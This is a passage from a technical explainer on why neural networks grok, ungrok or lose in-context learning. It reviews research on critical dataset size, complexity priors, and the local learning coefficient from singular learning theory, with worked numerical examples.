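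DeMoss and colleagues measured something closer to description length. They rounded and simplified a network's weights as far as they could without changing its loss by more than a set amount, then compressed the result with an ordinary file compressor. On four arithmetic tasks modulo 113, the compressed size rose while the networks memorised and fell as they generalised. Networks trained without regularisation penalties stayed large and never generalised during the experiment. These measurements support the view that grokking ends in a simpler solution, and they do not depend on norm alone. But the compressed size is only an upper limit on complexity, and even the most compressible networks were too large to yield a useful guarantee about test error. These sizes therefore cannot replace the illustrative 5,000 bits with a real figure.

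A third measure gives the opposite ranking. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, estimated the volume of the low-loss region around a trained network, by moving its weights in random directions until the loss passed a threshold. A large region suggests a simple solution, because the weights can be stored with less precision. In arithmetic modulo 97, the volume shrank steadily as the network grokked, so on this measure the general solution was the more complex one. Fan and colleagues suggest that volume is only loosely related to complexity, and that the final network is simple as an algorithm although its weights need precise values. (The local learning coefficient, which a later section covers, also depends on how loss rises around the weights.)

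Their results on images fit the crossover account better. When the researchers measured loss on only a few images, the networks trained on just those images had the largest low-loss regions. Adding data shrank nearly all the regions, but those of the networks that generalised poorly shrank fastest, until a network that generalised better had the largest. A solution's share of weight space can therefore change with n as the theory requires, although the modular arithmetic networks did not follow the pattern cleanly.

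### The critical dataset size

If the memorising solution becomes less efficient as n grows and the general one does not, the two should be equally efficient at some n, which Varma and colleagues call the *critical dataset size*. The network should grok when the dataset is well above this size, because weight decay then favours the general solution. If the dataset is well below it, the memorising solution is more efficient and the network should keep it.

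The critical size is a crossover point where the solutions are compared by norm instead of bits. Both solutions fit the training data and only their norms differ, so this corresponds to counting the table as complexity. More data shift the balance by increasing the norm that the memorising solution needs. They do not by themselves give fit more weight against a fixed weight decay, because the loss in these experiments is an average over examples.

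The strength of weight decay should not affect the critical size, because doubling it doubles the penalty on both solutions and leaves their ranking unchanged. Varma and colleagues prove a version of this for solutions that give identical outputs on the training data. Their result depends on how quickly a solution's outputs grow when all its weights grow together. If doubling the weights multiplies the outputs by at least four, the best network uses only the most efficient solution. If it multiplies them by less, the best network mixes all the available solutions and gives the efficient ones more strength. In the simulation, where the general solution had half the norm of the memorising one, the formula gives the general solution eight times the strength, regardless of the weight decay setting.

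### Taking the data away again

The account predicts that a network that has already grokked will return to memorising if it continues training on only a small part of its original data. The general solution still gives the right answer to every remaining example, but a lookup table for so few examples needs a smaller weight norm, so weight decay should slowly replace the general solution with the table.

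Varma and colleagues found this and named it *ungrokking*. They trained networks on all 12,769 sums until they were perfect, then continued training them on subsets of different sizes. With large subsets, the networks stayed accurate on the sums left out. Below a certain size, test accuracy fell almost to zero over a narrow range of sizes, while training accuracy remained perfect. The results were nearly the same for different strengths of weight decay. On nine other arithmetic and symmetry tasks, test accuracy often fell in the same way, and for most of them the threshold again did not depend on the strength of weight decay.

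Networks often lose old abilities when they train on new material, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. That can't explain ungrokking, because the researchers only removed examples. Ungrokking is therefore the best evidence for the account. It also shows most clearly that the rule is the less efficient solution when the dataset is small, because the network replaces a working rule with a memorised table that fits the data no better.

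The result also helps distinguish this account from a rival explanation of the critical size. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) describes solutions as points joined by paths that training can follow. Removing data removes paths, and below a critical size no path leads from the memorising solution to the general one, however long training lasts. This would explain why small datasets prevent grokking. But it doesn't explain why a network that starts with the general solution would leave it, and if the missing paths run in both directions, the network should be unable to leave.

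### Networks that settle in between

Near the critical size, the two solutions are about equally efficient, and the theory allows two outcomes. Training may end with one of the solutions, or with a mixture that gets only some of the test examples right. Varma and colleagues call the second outcome *semi-grokking*. Because the theory doesn't predict which outcome will occur, observing semi-grokking supports the theory less strongly than observing ungrokking does.

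They looked for partial generalisation by training on 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 examples, with 10 seeds for each. They chose sizes somewhat above their estimate of the critical size because grokking becomes extremely slow as the dataset shrinks, and because some seeds would by chance produce an unusually inefficient general solution or an unusually efficient memorising one. At least 6 of the 200 runs had clearly settled at partial generalisation when training ended, and one of these reached 83% test accuracy.

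Many other runs plateaued at a middling accuracy before improving further. One run with 1,532 examples reached about 55% after 8 million passes through the data, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100% as its parameter norm suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues suggest that training had found an even more efficient version of the general solution. They also expect that many of the six would have generalised fully with more training. Semi-grokking may therefore be a long plateau before full generalisation in some runs and a stable mixture in others.

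The two experiments gave different critical sizes. Networks trained from scratch could reach about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples, while networks that had already grokked fell to about 70% with only 800 to 1,000. If the critical size depended only on the costs of two fixed solutions, it would be the same in both experiments. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the initial weights and the course of training affect which versions of each solution a network finds.

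In a related comparison on small datasets, networks that began with the general solution always reached a lower training loss than networks that began from random weights. Training from scratch was thus missing better solutions that existed, and the threshold from ungrokking is probably the closer guide to relative cost. The missing paths of the rival explanation may account for part of the difference between the thresholds. (The lower range lies close to the 733 examples of the illustration only by coincidence.)

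### Grokking without weight decay

This explanation depends on weight decay, but Power and colleagues saw grokking without it in the million-step run described in the first section. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent also favours efficient solutions, though more weakly, and that weight decay adds to this effect. This would explain why grokking is slower and rarer without weight decay, but they did not test the idea.

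Several experiments found that grokking is rarer without weight decay. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), a one-layer transformer learning modular addition did not grok without it. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) used addition modulo 31, and none of five runs without weight decay generalised within 15,000 passes through the data, whereas every run with a small amount did. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained a network of about 12,000 parameters on addition modulo 10, with ten seeds per setting. The network grokked in 20% of runs without weight decay, in 90% with a setting of 0.1, and in none with a setting of 1.0, where the penalty was too strong for it to learn. So weight decay is not strictly necessary, but its strength greatly affects whether a network groks. This is compatible with the ungrokking result, because weight decay can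 change the chance of reaching the lower-cost solution without changing the relative cost of the two solutions.

Weight decay may also help for a different reason. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) argues that it mainly prevents rounding errors and stops the network from lowering its loss just by scaling up its outputs. On this view, a network without weight decay keeps its memorised answers because training stalls, not because it lacks a preference for small weights. This could explain many failures to grok. It does not obviously explain why a network that has already learned the rule abandons it when its dataset shrinks, a result that follows directly from the efficiency account.

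Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, present the most direct challenge to explanations of grokking based on weight decay or a falling norm. They trained a "teacher" network on addition and subtraction modulo 113 until it grokked. They then trained a "student" network on the same operations modulo 107, using only 20% of the pairs and adding the teacher's output probabilities as a target. The student generalised with or without weight decay, and its norm increased throughout. Without the teacher, no network generalised from 20% of the pairs, even after 30,000 passes. The researchers conclude that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is essential to grokking, and that their results refute these explanations.

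The first conclusion is sound, but the evidence doesn't fully support the second. A rising norm does not show that the memorising solution was more efficient, because efficiency depends on the size of the logits relative to the norm, and without weight decay a network can keep lowering its loss by increasing both. The teacher's probabilities also gave the student more information per example than labels alone, so training on 20% of the pairs with a teacher is not equivalent to training on 20% without one.

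The experiment also uses a different threshold. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi put the critical size at about 25% of the pairs, or about 2,860 examples, because networks without a teacher did not grok at or below that level. Yet the run by Varma and colleagues that paused at 55% eventually generalised from 12% of its pairs, after millions of passes. The 25% figure therefore marks how much data a network needs to generalise within a given amount of training, which depends on speed as well as cost. Likewise, So and colleagues define the critical size as the smallest tested dataset that reaches a chosen accuracy within 50,000 updates. Neither measure locates the dataset size at which the two solutions cost the same. The ungrokking experiments come closer by starting from the general solution and removing data.

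## Why does a network first learn to handle new tasks from context and then lose that ability?

A lookup table for addition needs a new entry for every training example, but a network that memorises tasks only has to store each task once. If all its training sequences come from the same 256 tasks, it still has only 256 tasks to store after a million sequences, while the benefit of knowing them grows with every sequence. The crossover result then implies that the network should memorise the tasks in the long run, even if it learns a simpler general method first.

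*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) gives an early version of this explanation. In its experiments, a method that fitted the training data better slowly replaced one that worked on new tasks, and the paper suggests that the better-fitting method was perhaps also more complex. Wurgaft and colleagues turned the idea into a formula that predicts when the switch will happen, and tested it on small transformers in three settings.

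### Training on a fixed set of tasks

Before training, Wurgaft and colleagues drew T tasks at random from a broad distribution. At each training step they picked tasks from this fixed set and generated sequences from them, so the tasks recurred during training but the sequences almost never did. In this section, n is the number of training steps. Every step in a run used the same number of sequences (64 or 128, depending on the setting), so the number of examples seen is proportional to n.

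In the first setting, Balls and Urns, each task is an urn with its own mixture of ball types. The network receives a series of random draws from one urn and predicts the type of the next ball. In linear regression, each task is a hidden list of coefficients. The network receives several inputs, each a list of random numbers, along with their outputs. Each output is the sum of the input's numbers weighted by the coefficients, plus a little noise. The network then predicts the output for another input.

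In classification, each task is an item, represented by a list of random numbers, with a label of 0 or 1. A sequence shows noisy versions of several items with their labels, then another noisy version of one of them, which the network must label. This simplifies the handwritten-character task that Singh and colleagues used.

The researchers varied the number of tasks, T, from 4 to 4,096 and trained most networks for 100,000 steps. They tested each network on new sequences from the training tasks and on sequences from new tasks drawn from the same broad distribution.

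### Two ways to use the context

The memorising solution computes the probability of each of its T stored tasks given the sequence so far, then averages their predictions, weighted by those probabilities. The general solution does the same calculation over the whole distribution from which the training tasks were drawn.

Suppose the balls are red or blue and there are only two training urns, one with 90% red balls and the other with 20%. The first three draws are red, red and blue. The first urn gives this sequence a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and the second gives it 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. The memorising solution therefore puts 72% of its weight on the first urn and 28% on the second, and predicts red with a probability of about 0.70. The general solution treats every possible mixture as equally likely before the draws, so it makes the best prediction by adding one to the count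 of each type and taking proportions. This gives red a probability of (2 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 0.60. If the balls come from the first urn, the true probability is 0.90, so the memorising solution's prediction is closer.

The ranking reverses with a new urn. Suppose half of its balls are red, and 100 draws give 50 of each type. These draws are more than a trillion times as likely with the 20% urn as with the 90% urn, so the memorising solution predicts red with a probability of 0.2, while the general solution predicts it with a probability of 0.5.

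In linear regression, the memorising solution tests each of the T stored lists of coefficients on the examples in the sequence and gives the most weight to the lists with the smallest errors. The general solution is ridge regression, which estimates the coefficients from the examples while pulling them slightly towards zero. In classification, the memorising solution compares the final item with the T stored items and doesn't use the context. The general solution compares the final item with the other items in the sequence and copies the labels of the closest ones.

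The memorising solution has the lowest possible expected loss on the training tasks, so the loss gap favours it, but the gap shrinks as T grows. With two types of ball and 4,096 training urns, neighbouring urns would differ in their share of red balls by about one part in 4,096. They could not be told apart from a few hundred draws, so averaging over the stored urns would give nearly the same prediction as averaging over all possible urns.

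Wurgaft and colleagues compared each network's outputs with those of the general and memorising solutions to see which one it was using. Their measure, *relative distance*, is 0 when the outputs match the general solution and 1 when they match the memorising one. With few tasks, the networks memorised almost at once, and with many they often stayed close to the general solution for the whole run. Transience appeared at intermediate numbers, such as 64 regression tasks, 256 urns or 512 classification items. In classification, often only one or two of the tested values of T produced it.

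The decline of *induction heads* can't fully explain transience. An induction head is a circuit that finds an earlier copy of the current item and reads off what came after it, and earlier work had linked its decline to transience in classification. But the urn networks also showed transience, even though they had only one layer and never formed an induction head.

### From training steps to effective examples

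The earlier formula for posterior odds assumes an ideal Bayesian learner, so it counts every example in full. A network changes its weights only slightly at each step and learns less from a sequence than an ideal learner does. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore replace the number of examples with an *effective number of examples*, which is how many an ideal learner would need to learn as much as the network has.

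To estimate it, they assume that a network's loss falls as a power of training time, a pattern that researchers have found in many networks:

L(n) ≈ L(∞) + A / n^α

L(∞) is the level towards which the loss falls, A sets the size of the part that training can remove, and α determines how quickly that part shrinks. Adding up the removable part of the loss over the first n steps gives a total that grows in proportion to n^(1−α), if α is between 0 and 1. Wurgaft and colleagues divide this total by the loss that an ideal learner would remove in a single update, which gives

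effective number of examples = γ × n^(1−α)

where γ (gamma) collects the constants.

If α is 0.5 and γ is 1, the effective number of examples is the square root of n. A hundred steps then count as 10 examples, ten thousand as 100, and a million as 1,000. If α is 0 and γ is 1, every step counts as one example and the formula reduces to the one for an ideal learner.

The derivation is loose because the final formula uses one γ for both solutions and every T. The loss in the denominator belongs to a particular solution, so γ should differ between the two solutions and change with T. The power of n is therefore better understood as an assumption about how fast evidence accumulates, and it should be judged by how well it fits the experiments.

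Using this number in the formula for posterior odds, with natural logarithms, gives

log posterior odds for memorising = γ × n^(1−α) × loss gap − difference in complexity cost

The loss gap here is the general solution's loss on the training tasks minus the memorising solution's. Early in training, the loss-gap term is too small to outweigh the difference in complexity, which would explain why a network learns the general solution first even though it fits those tasks less well.

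### The cost of storing T tasks

The second assumption is that networks have a simplicity prior. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate the complexity of each solution by writing it as a short Python program and compressing the program along with any data it needs. For the memorising solution, the data include the T stored tasks. They remove comments and spare spaces from the code, store each number as its difference from the previous one, and run four file compressors. Their estimate, K, is the size of the smallest result in bits.

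The general solution's program stays the same size as the number of tasks, T, increases, but the memorising solution's program grows with every task. For example, memorising 256 urns with 8 types of ball requires storing 2,048 probabilities. At 32 bits each, they take up 65,536 bits before compression, and random numbers compress poorly.

A prior of 2⁻ᴷ would make such a solution almost impossible to reach, so the formula uses a prior proportional to 2^(−K^β) instead. With β at 0.5, a solution of 65,536 bits would be penalised as if it were only 256 bits. When Wurgaft and colleagues left β out, the formula penalised complexity far more than the transformers did, and when they left α out, it predicted that memorising would take over much too fast.

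The exponent β is meant to convert the length of a program into the difficulty of implementing it in a transformer. No theory gives its value, so the researchers fitted it to the networks' behaviour. The compressed size determines how the complexity penalty changes with T, but the fitted value of β largely determines how much weight that penalty has relative to the evidence.

### When the switch should come

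The switch should come when the two terms are equal. Solving for n gives the time of transience:

n* = [difference in complexity cost ÷ (γ × loss gap)]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose the memorising solution is 20 nats more complex than the one that learns from context, but its loss is 0.1 nats lower per effective example, with γ = 1 and α = 0.5. It needs 200 effective examples to make up the difference, which takes 200² = 40,000 steps. At 10,000 steps it is still 10 nats behind, so the odds against it are about 22,000 to 1. By 90,000 steps it is 10 nats ahead, and the odds are about 22,000 to 1 in its favour.

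If the difference in complexity doubles to 40 nats, the memorising solution needs 400 effective examples, and the switch comes at 160,000 steps, four times as late. If the loss gap also halves to 0.05, it needs 800 effective examples, and the switch comes at 640,000 steps, 16 times as late. For an ideal learner, with α at 0, the same changes would make the switch only two and four times as late, so slow learning magnifies the effect of any change in the complexity difference or the loss gap.

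Adding tasks raises the complexity penalty for memorising and reduces the loss gap. But doubling T doesn't necessarily double the difference in penalty between the two solutions. If the stored tasks account for nearly all of the memorising solution's size, doubling T roughly doubles K and so multiplies its penalty by 2^β. With β and α both at 0.5 and an unchanged loss gap, the penalty would rise by a factor of about 1.4 and the time of transience would only double. The time would then rise faster than T only because the loss gap shrinks. With other exponents, the larger penalty alone could produce a faster-than-linear rise.

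As the loss gap approaches zero, the predicted time approaches infinity. A network with enough training tasks could then keep its general ability no matter how long it trained. Researchers dispute whether this happens in practice, as a later section discusses.

The formula also predicts the network's outputs during the switch. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that a network averages the two solutions' predictions, weighting each by that solution's posterior probability. In the urn example, the memorising solution gave red a probability of 0.70 and the general solution gave it 0.60, so the network should give it 0.65 when the two solutions are equally probable. The weights change fastest around that point. In the example with a switch at 40,000 steps, the memorising solution's weight rises from 10% to 90% between about 32,000 and 49,000 steps.

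### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on 72 maps of conditions. Each map covered 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks, measured at many points in training. The maps differed in setting, sequence length, task size and network width. For each map, they adjusted α, β and γ until the predicted outputs matched the transformer's as closely as possible on 80% of the conditions, and kept the other 20% for testing.

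In linear regression, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions (an R-squared of 0.97). In classification, the mean agreement between its predictions and the networks' was 0.92, and in Balls and Urns the mean rank correlation was 0.97. The formula's posterior probabilities also correlated with relative distance at 0.98 or 0.99 in each setting, although the researchers had not fitted them to that distance.

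Wurgaft and colleagues' formula uses only three parameters for a whole map. *Competition Dynamics* also describes a network as a blend of solutions, but it fits the solutions' weights separately for every combination of T and training time. Wurgaft and colleagues calculate that this would have required more than 900 parameters for many of their maps. Their formula could easily have failed, because it must get the weights for all these conditions from a single equation.

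Some of the agreement is less surprising because the networks' outputs usually lay close to a blend of the two solutions, so any formula with roughly the right weights would predict them well. Relative distance is also calculated from the same outputs the researchers used for fitting, so the high correlations are not a fully independent test. The held-out conditions came from the same maps as the fitted ones, so they mainly test prediction within that range rather than beyond it.

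Predicting the time of transience is a harder test. In Balls and Urns, the researchers trained networks for 100,000 steps with up to 128 tasks, 2 million steps with 256, and 10 million with 512. The time of transience rose faster than T, as predicted. The formula matched most of the observed times, but it missed the last two because the networks moved towards memorising more slowly than the formula predicts. The learning rate decreased during these runs, and a later section covers how such schedules affect the switch.

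Wider networks memorised at higher values of T, and the fitted value of β fell exponentially with width. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that larger networks may penalise complexity less. This is plausible, since a wider network has more room to store tasks, but the formula did not predict the effect in advance, and the fit accounted for it by changing β.

### A similar delay with Markov chains

Gibson, Cui and Reddy provide evidence from a different task in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026). Each task was a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of ten-state chains. Over a middle range of T, the networks learned a general method and later switched to relying on memorised chains.

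The delay before memorising rose steeply with the number of chains, T. The main term in the curve that Gibson and colleagues fitted is proportional to 1/(7,000 − T)², so it is four times as large for 4,000 chains as for 1,000, and 16 times as large for 5,500. It becomes infinite at about 7,000 chains. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains that the networks memorised, put the limit at about 5,000.

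These results support the faster-than-linear rise, but the proposed cause is different. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the delay becomes infinite only as the loss gap disappears. Gibson and colleagues think their networks reach a limit on how many chains they can store and retrieve, even though memorising would still lower the loss. In a simplified model of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that turns a stored task into predictions cut the limit by a factor of ten. Network capacity may therefore set a cutoff that a smooth complexity penalty does not capture.

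The experiments also show that the two solutions can be separate mechanisms inside a network. The general solution used an induction head to find earlier occurrences of the current state and combine the states that followed them. The memorising solution averaged information from the whole sequence into a summary that identified the chain, and a later layer used this summary to produce that chain's stored probabilities. When Gibson and colleagues replaced the summary for one chain with the summary for another, the network predicted as if the sequence came from the second chain.

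Early in training, these networks used a third solution, predicting the next state only from how often each state had appeared in the sequence, without using the current state. With more than about 94 chains, they moved from this cruder general method to the better one, and some later switched to memorising, as in the earlier example where the preferred solution changed twice. With fewer chains, they went straight from the crude method to memorising. Networks could also skip the middle solution if it were too complex, but Gibson and colleagues attribute the skip to differences in learning speed, which a later section covers.

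### Where the formula needs help

The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues can explain why a network that has learned the general solution later drops it, but not how the network learned it. Before any training data, the formula gives nearly all the weight to the simpler of its two candidate solutions, the general one, so an untrained network should already handle new tasks. Real networks first have to learn both solutions. The researchers therefore apply the formula only after a network's outputs have come close to some blend of the two, and they chose the cutoff by judgement.

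The complexity estimate failed in three of the classification maps, where each item was a list of 16 numbers. When there were few items to store, the two programs compressed to about the same size and the two solutions had similar losses, so the formula gave neither a clear advantage. But the transformers stayed close to the memorising solution. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that storing a few items must be much simpler for a transformer than copying a label from the context. When they multiplied the size of the general solution's program by five in these maps, the formula fitted well, though it still underestimated memorising for some small values of T.

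This correction affected only 3 of the 72 maps, but the reason for it applies more widely. A line of Python can call a mathematical library function that a transformer would have to build from its weights, and the compressed size doesn't include that function's code. A short program may therefore describe a solution that is hard for the network to implement.

The formula predicts that the memorising solution's weight approaches 100% as long as its loss is lower, but with a constant learning rate, the blend often levelled off before reaching full memorising. The formula also describes outputs only on sequences from the training tasks, so it describes the preference behind transience but doesn't directly predict how accuracy on new tasks declines.

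In the experiment of Singh and colleagues, copying from the context was enough to solve every training example. But the training loss kept falling as the network switched from copying to memorising, so its copying was probably imperfect, and knowing the labels could still reduce the loss. If copying were perfect, there would be no loss gap to offset the added complexity of memorising, and the result would conflict with this account. In the classification setting of Wurgaft and colleagues, the gap arises because noise in the items makes it harder to find the right label to copy.

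### Is the general solution an unfinished version of the memorising one?

Turnbull and Simon offer a different explanation of transience in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026). They studied linear regression tasks with kernel regression, which learns only how much weight to give each fixed feature of the input. They split the memorising solution into polynomial parts of increasing degree and calculated the order in which the method learns them.

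The network first learns the average of the training tasks. It then learns the degree-three parts of the solution, which estimate the coefficients from the examples in the sequence. At this stage the method approximates ridge regression, so it works on new tasks. Parts of higher degree then shift each estimate towards the nearest training task, and performance on new tasks declines. On this view, the general solution is an early approximation to the memorising one rather than a separate solution, and the network loses it as it learns the remaining parts.

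Turnbull and Simon tested this idea on 12-layer transformers. They built several sets of 256 tasks with the same average and the same spread in every direction, but with different kurtosis, a statistic that depends on how often extreme values occur. With an ordinary random set, the networks learned the general solution and then memorised. With kurtosis at 30% of its original value, they began to memorise later, and with no kurtosis they kept the general solution for the whole run.

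The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues has trouble explaining this result. T was the same in every set, so storing the 256 tasks should take roughly the same number of bits each time. Turnbull and Simon also found that the memorising solution's loss differed too little between sets to explain the delay. The difficulty of memorising evidently depends on how the tasks are arranged as well as how many there are, so the size of a compressed table of tasks doesn't fully measure it.

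The result is easier to reconcile with the crossover idea itself, because the higher-degree parts are more complex, they improve the fit to the training tasks, and the network learns them only after more data. The dispute is mainly about whether a network moves between two separate mechanisms or keeps refining one. The circuits Gibson and colleagues found are evidence for separate mechanisms in Markov chains, but they don't show whether the same is true for regression, the only task Turnbull and Simon analysed.

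### Transience beside grokking

In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, the number of tasks, T, plays the same role as dataset size does in grokking. Increasing T at a fixed training time means that memorising requires storing more, which moves networks towards the general solution. Increasing n with T fixed adds evidence without adding anything to store, which moves them towards memorising.

The switches in grokking and transience happen when they do for different reasons. A grokking network usually trains on the same examples throughout, so n is fixed. Whether n is above or below the crossover point determines which solution the network should end with, while learning speed and weight decay affect when it gets there. In the transience experiments, every step brings new sequences, so n grows during training and passes the crossover point. The table therefore uses n for the number of distinct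 examples in grokking and the number of training steps on new sequences in transience.

| | Grokking | Transience |
|---|---|---|
| What the network memorises | Answers to individual examples | The T training tasks |
| Does the cost of memorising grow with n? | Yes | No, only with T |
| Solution with the higher fixed cost | General | Memorising, unless T is very small |
| Solution that wins when n is large | General | Memorising, if a loss gap remains and the network can store the tasks |

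## Does complexity measured inside the network behave as predicted?

Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing a Python program, and had to fit an exponent to convert the program's length into its difficulty for a transformer. Measuring complexity in the trained network itself would avoid that conversion. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed from algebraic geometry, provides such a measure, the *local learning coefficient*. It is roughly half the number of parameters that affect the loss near a solution. The theory also gives a formula for how heavily that complexity counts for a given number of examples, n.

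### Why the number of weights is the wrong count

Schwarz's rule adds a penalty of half of log n for every free parameter. A memorising solution and a general solution in the same network have the same number of weights, so they receive the same penalty. The rule therefore cannot explain why a network would learn one at small n and the other at large n.

Counting weights also overstates complexity. If a ReLU neuron has one incoming weight and one outgoing weight, doubling the first and halving the second leaves the output unchanged. Only the product of the two weights matters, so the neuron has one effective parameter. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) explains *singular* models through this kind of rescaling. In a singular model, different settings of the weights can implement the same function.

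The overcount can be large. Suppose two layers without activation functions turn 100 numbers into r intermediate numbers and then back into 100. The layers have 200 × r weights, but the output depends only on the product of the two weight matrices, which can vary in r × (200 − r) independent ways. With r = 50, the layers have 10,000 weights but 7,500 effective parameters, and with r = 100, they have 20,000 weights but only 10,000 effective parameters.

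### A sharp minimum and a flat one

The local learning coefficient, or learning coefficient, measures how quickly the set of good weights shrinks as we lower the maximum allowed loss. For example, two networks might each have a single weight, w, and perform best at w = 0. If moving w away from 0 raises the loss by w² in the first network and by w⁴ in the second, the second has a flatter minimum.

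If we accept any weight that raises the loss by at most 0.0001, the first network's weight can be anywhere from −0.01 to 0.01, and the second's anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1. If we make the limit 10,000 times smaller, the first range becomes 100 times narrower and the second only 10 times narrower. With a limit of ε, the widths are proportional to ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/4), and these exponents are the two networks' learning coefficients.

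With many weights, volume replaces width:

volume of weights within ε of the minimum loss ∝ ε^λ

where λ (lambda) is the learning coefficient. This holds as ε approaches zero, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. If the loss rises quadratically in every direction, a network with k weights has a λ of k/2. A direction in which the loss does not change at all adds nothing to λ. A low λ therefore means, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, that more of the nearby weight settings have a similarly low loss.

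The learning coefficient λ depends on how the acceptable range of w scales with ε, not on how steep the loss is. If the loss rises by 10,000 × w² instead of w², the range is 100 times narrower at every ε, but it still shrinks as ε^(1/2), so λ is still 1/2.

### The free energy formula

The volume matters because a Bayesian learner adds up the probability of all the weight settings that implement a solution. If a setting's loss is ε nats per example above the minimum, its likelihood after n examples is lower than the best setting's by a factor of e^(nε). Settings with an excess loss well above 1/n therefore contribute almost nothing, and the volume that still counts is proportional to (1/n)^λ. Taking the negative logarithm gives a penalty of λ log n.

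At 10,000 examples, the complexity penalty is about 4.6 nats for the sharp minimum above and 2.3 nats for the flat one. The sharp minimum's penalty equals Schwarz's ½ log n for one parameter, and the flat minimum's is half that.

Watanabe's free energy formula combines this charge with the loss:

free energy = n × loss + λ × log n + smaller terms

The *free energy* of a solution is the negative logarithm of the average probability that the weights around it give to the data, with the average weighted by their prior. Like total message length earlier, it is lowest for the solution with the highest posterior. The smaller terms include the effect of the prior and grow no faster than log log n, which is only about 2.6 at a million examples.

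Now suppose a complex solution has a lower loss than a simple one but a higher λ. If the smaller terms cancel, subtracting one free energy from the other gives

log posterior odds for the complex solution = n × loss gap − difference in λ × log n

The odds are even when

n / log n = difference in λ ÷ loss gap

If the loss gap is 0.01 nats per example and the difference in λ is 50, then n / log n must be 5,000, which puts the crossover near 54,500 examples. At 10,000 examples, the complex solution has saved 100 nats but pays an extra charge of about 461. At 54,500, both figures are about 545. At 100,000, it has saved 1,000 nats for a charge of about 576. (The equation also has a solution just above n = 1, but the formula is an approximation for large n and means nothing there.)

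If the complexity penalty were fixed, doubling the difference in penalty would double the crossover point. Here the penalty grows as evidence accumulates, so doubling the difference in λ to 100 moves the crossover to about 116,700 examples, slightly more than double.

### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can compute the volume directly for a network with millions of weights. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced both the coefficient and a method for estimating it by sampling. A program starts from the trained weights and takes many small steps, each partly downhill on the loss and partly random. A weak pull towards the starting point keeps it nearby. The estimate is

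estimated λ = s × (average loss at the sampled weights − loss at the trained weights)

where s is an effective sample size that controls how far the sampler strays. Larger values of s keep it closer to the minimum.

The one-weight examples show why this works. If the sampler visits weights in proportion to e^(−s × loss), the average excess loss is 1/(2s) at the sharp minimum and 1/(4s) at the flat one. Multiplying by s gives 1/2 and 1/4, the correct coefficients.

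Lakkapragada checked the estimator on the pair of layers described above, for which theory gives the exact answer. His estimates followed a curve of the predicted shape but were somewhat low. At r = 50, his fitted curve gives about 3,295, and the exact value is 3,750. He also tested polynomials, where λ should be about half the degree, and the estimates were again too low. High powers of a number below 1 are tiny, so changing their coefficients hardly affects the loss. This is a more likely explanation than his suggestion that restricting the inputs to a short interval lets different polynomials behave identically, because two different polynomials can't agree across a whole interval.

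The method has practical drawbacks too. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes the pull towards the starting point as ad hoc and notes that the sampler needs many passes through the data to settle. The estimates are therefore more useful for comparing similar networks under the same settings than for use in the free energy formula.

### A detour through ridge regression

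In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used the free energy formula to explain transience and then measured the learning coefficients. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on in-context linear regression. Each task had eight coefficients, and each sequence contained up to 16 examples. The number of tasks, T, ranged from 1 to 32,768, and one additional network received a new task with every sequence. All the networks started from the same weights and trained without weight decay for 150,000 steps, or about 154 million sequences each.

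The general solution is again ridge regression. With a single regression coefficient and the noise level in this experiment, its estimate would be the sum of input × output, divided by the sum of the squared inputs plus 0.125. The estimate is zero before any examples, 1.78 after one example with an input of 1 and an output of 2, and 1.98 after 16 such examples. The 0.125 pulls the estimate towards zero when there are few examples, because the tasks came from a bell curve centred on zero. Ridge regression is the best possible method when every sequence has a new task from that curve.

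Ridge regression and the memorising solution differ most in the first few predictions of a sequence. Five examples are too few to determine eight unknown numbers, but they may be enough to identify one stored task. Carroll and colleagues trained and tested the networks on their predictions at every position, so these early differences affected both training and test results.

For T between 16 and 128, the loss on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose to that of the memorising solution. With fewer tasks the networks went more directly to memorising, and with 362 or more they approached ridge regression and stayed there. The table gives the training step at which each network did best on new tasks.

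| Tasks (T) | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks | Behaviour at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | Memorising |
| 32 | 3,180 | Memorising |
| 64 | 9,200 | Memorising |
| 128 | 14,700 | Memorising |
| 256 | 29,700 | In between |
| 512 | 34,400 | Ridge regression |

Carroll and colleagues also looked for the detour in the networks' behaviour. At many points in training, they recorded every network's predictions on 512 sequences from a task that all the training mixtures shared. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these predictions varied most. The second direction tracked the difference between ridge regression and memorising, although the researchers had not given the analysis either solution. As T rose towards the level at which networks stopped memorising, the networks' paths bent further towards ridge regression before turning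 away.

This picture needs some caution because the first two directions captured only 27.5% of the variation, and this kind of analysis can produce similar curves even from random movement. Carroll and colleagues trusted the bend because it matched the rise and fall in performance on new tasks. They also found similar behaviour in three smaller networks.

### What the theory predicted and what they measured

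The free energy formula suggests three cases:

- With few tasks, the memorising solution should have both a lower loss and a lower λ than ridge regression, so the network has no reason to take a detour.
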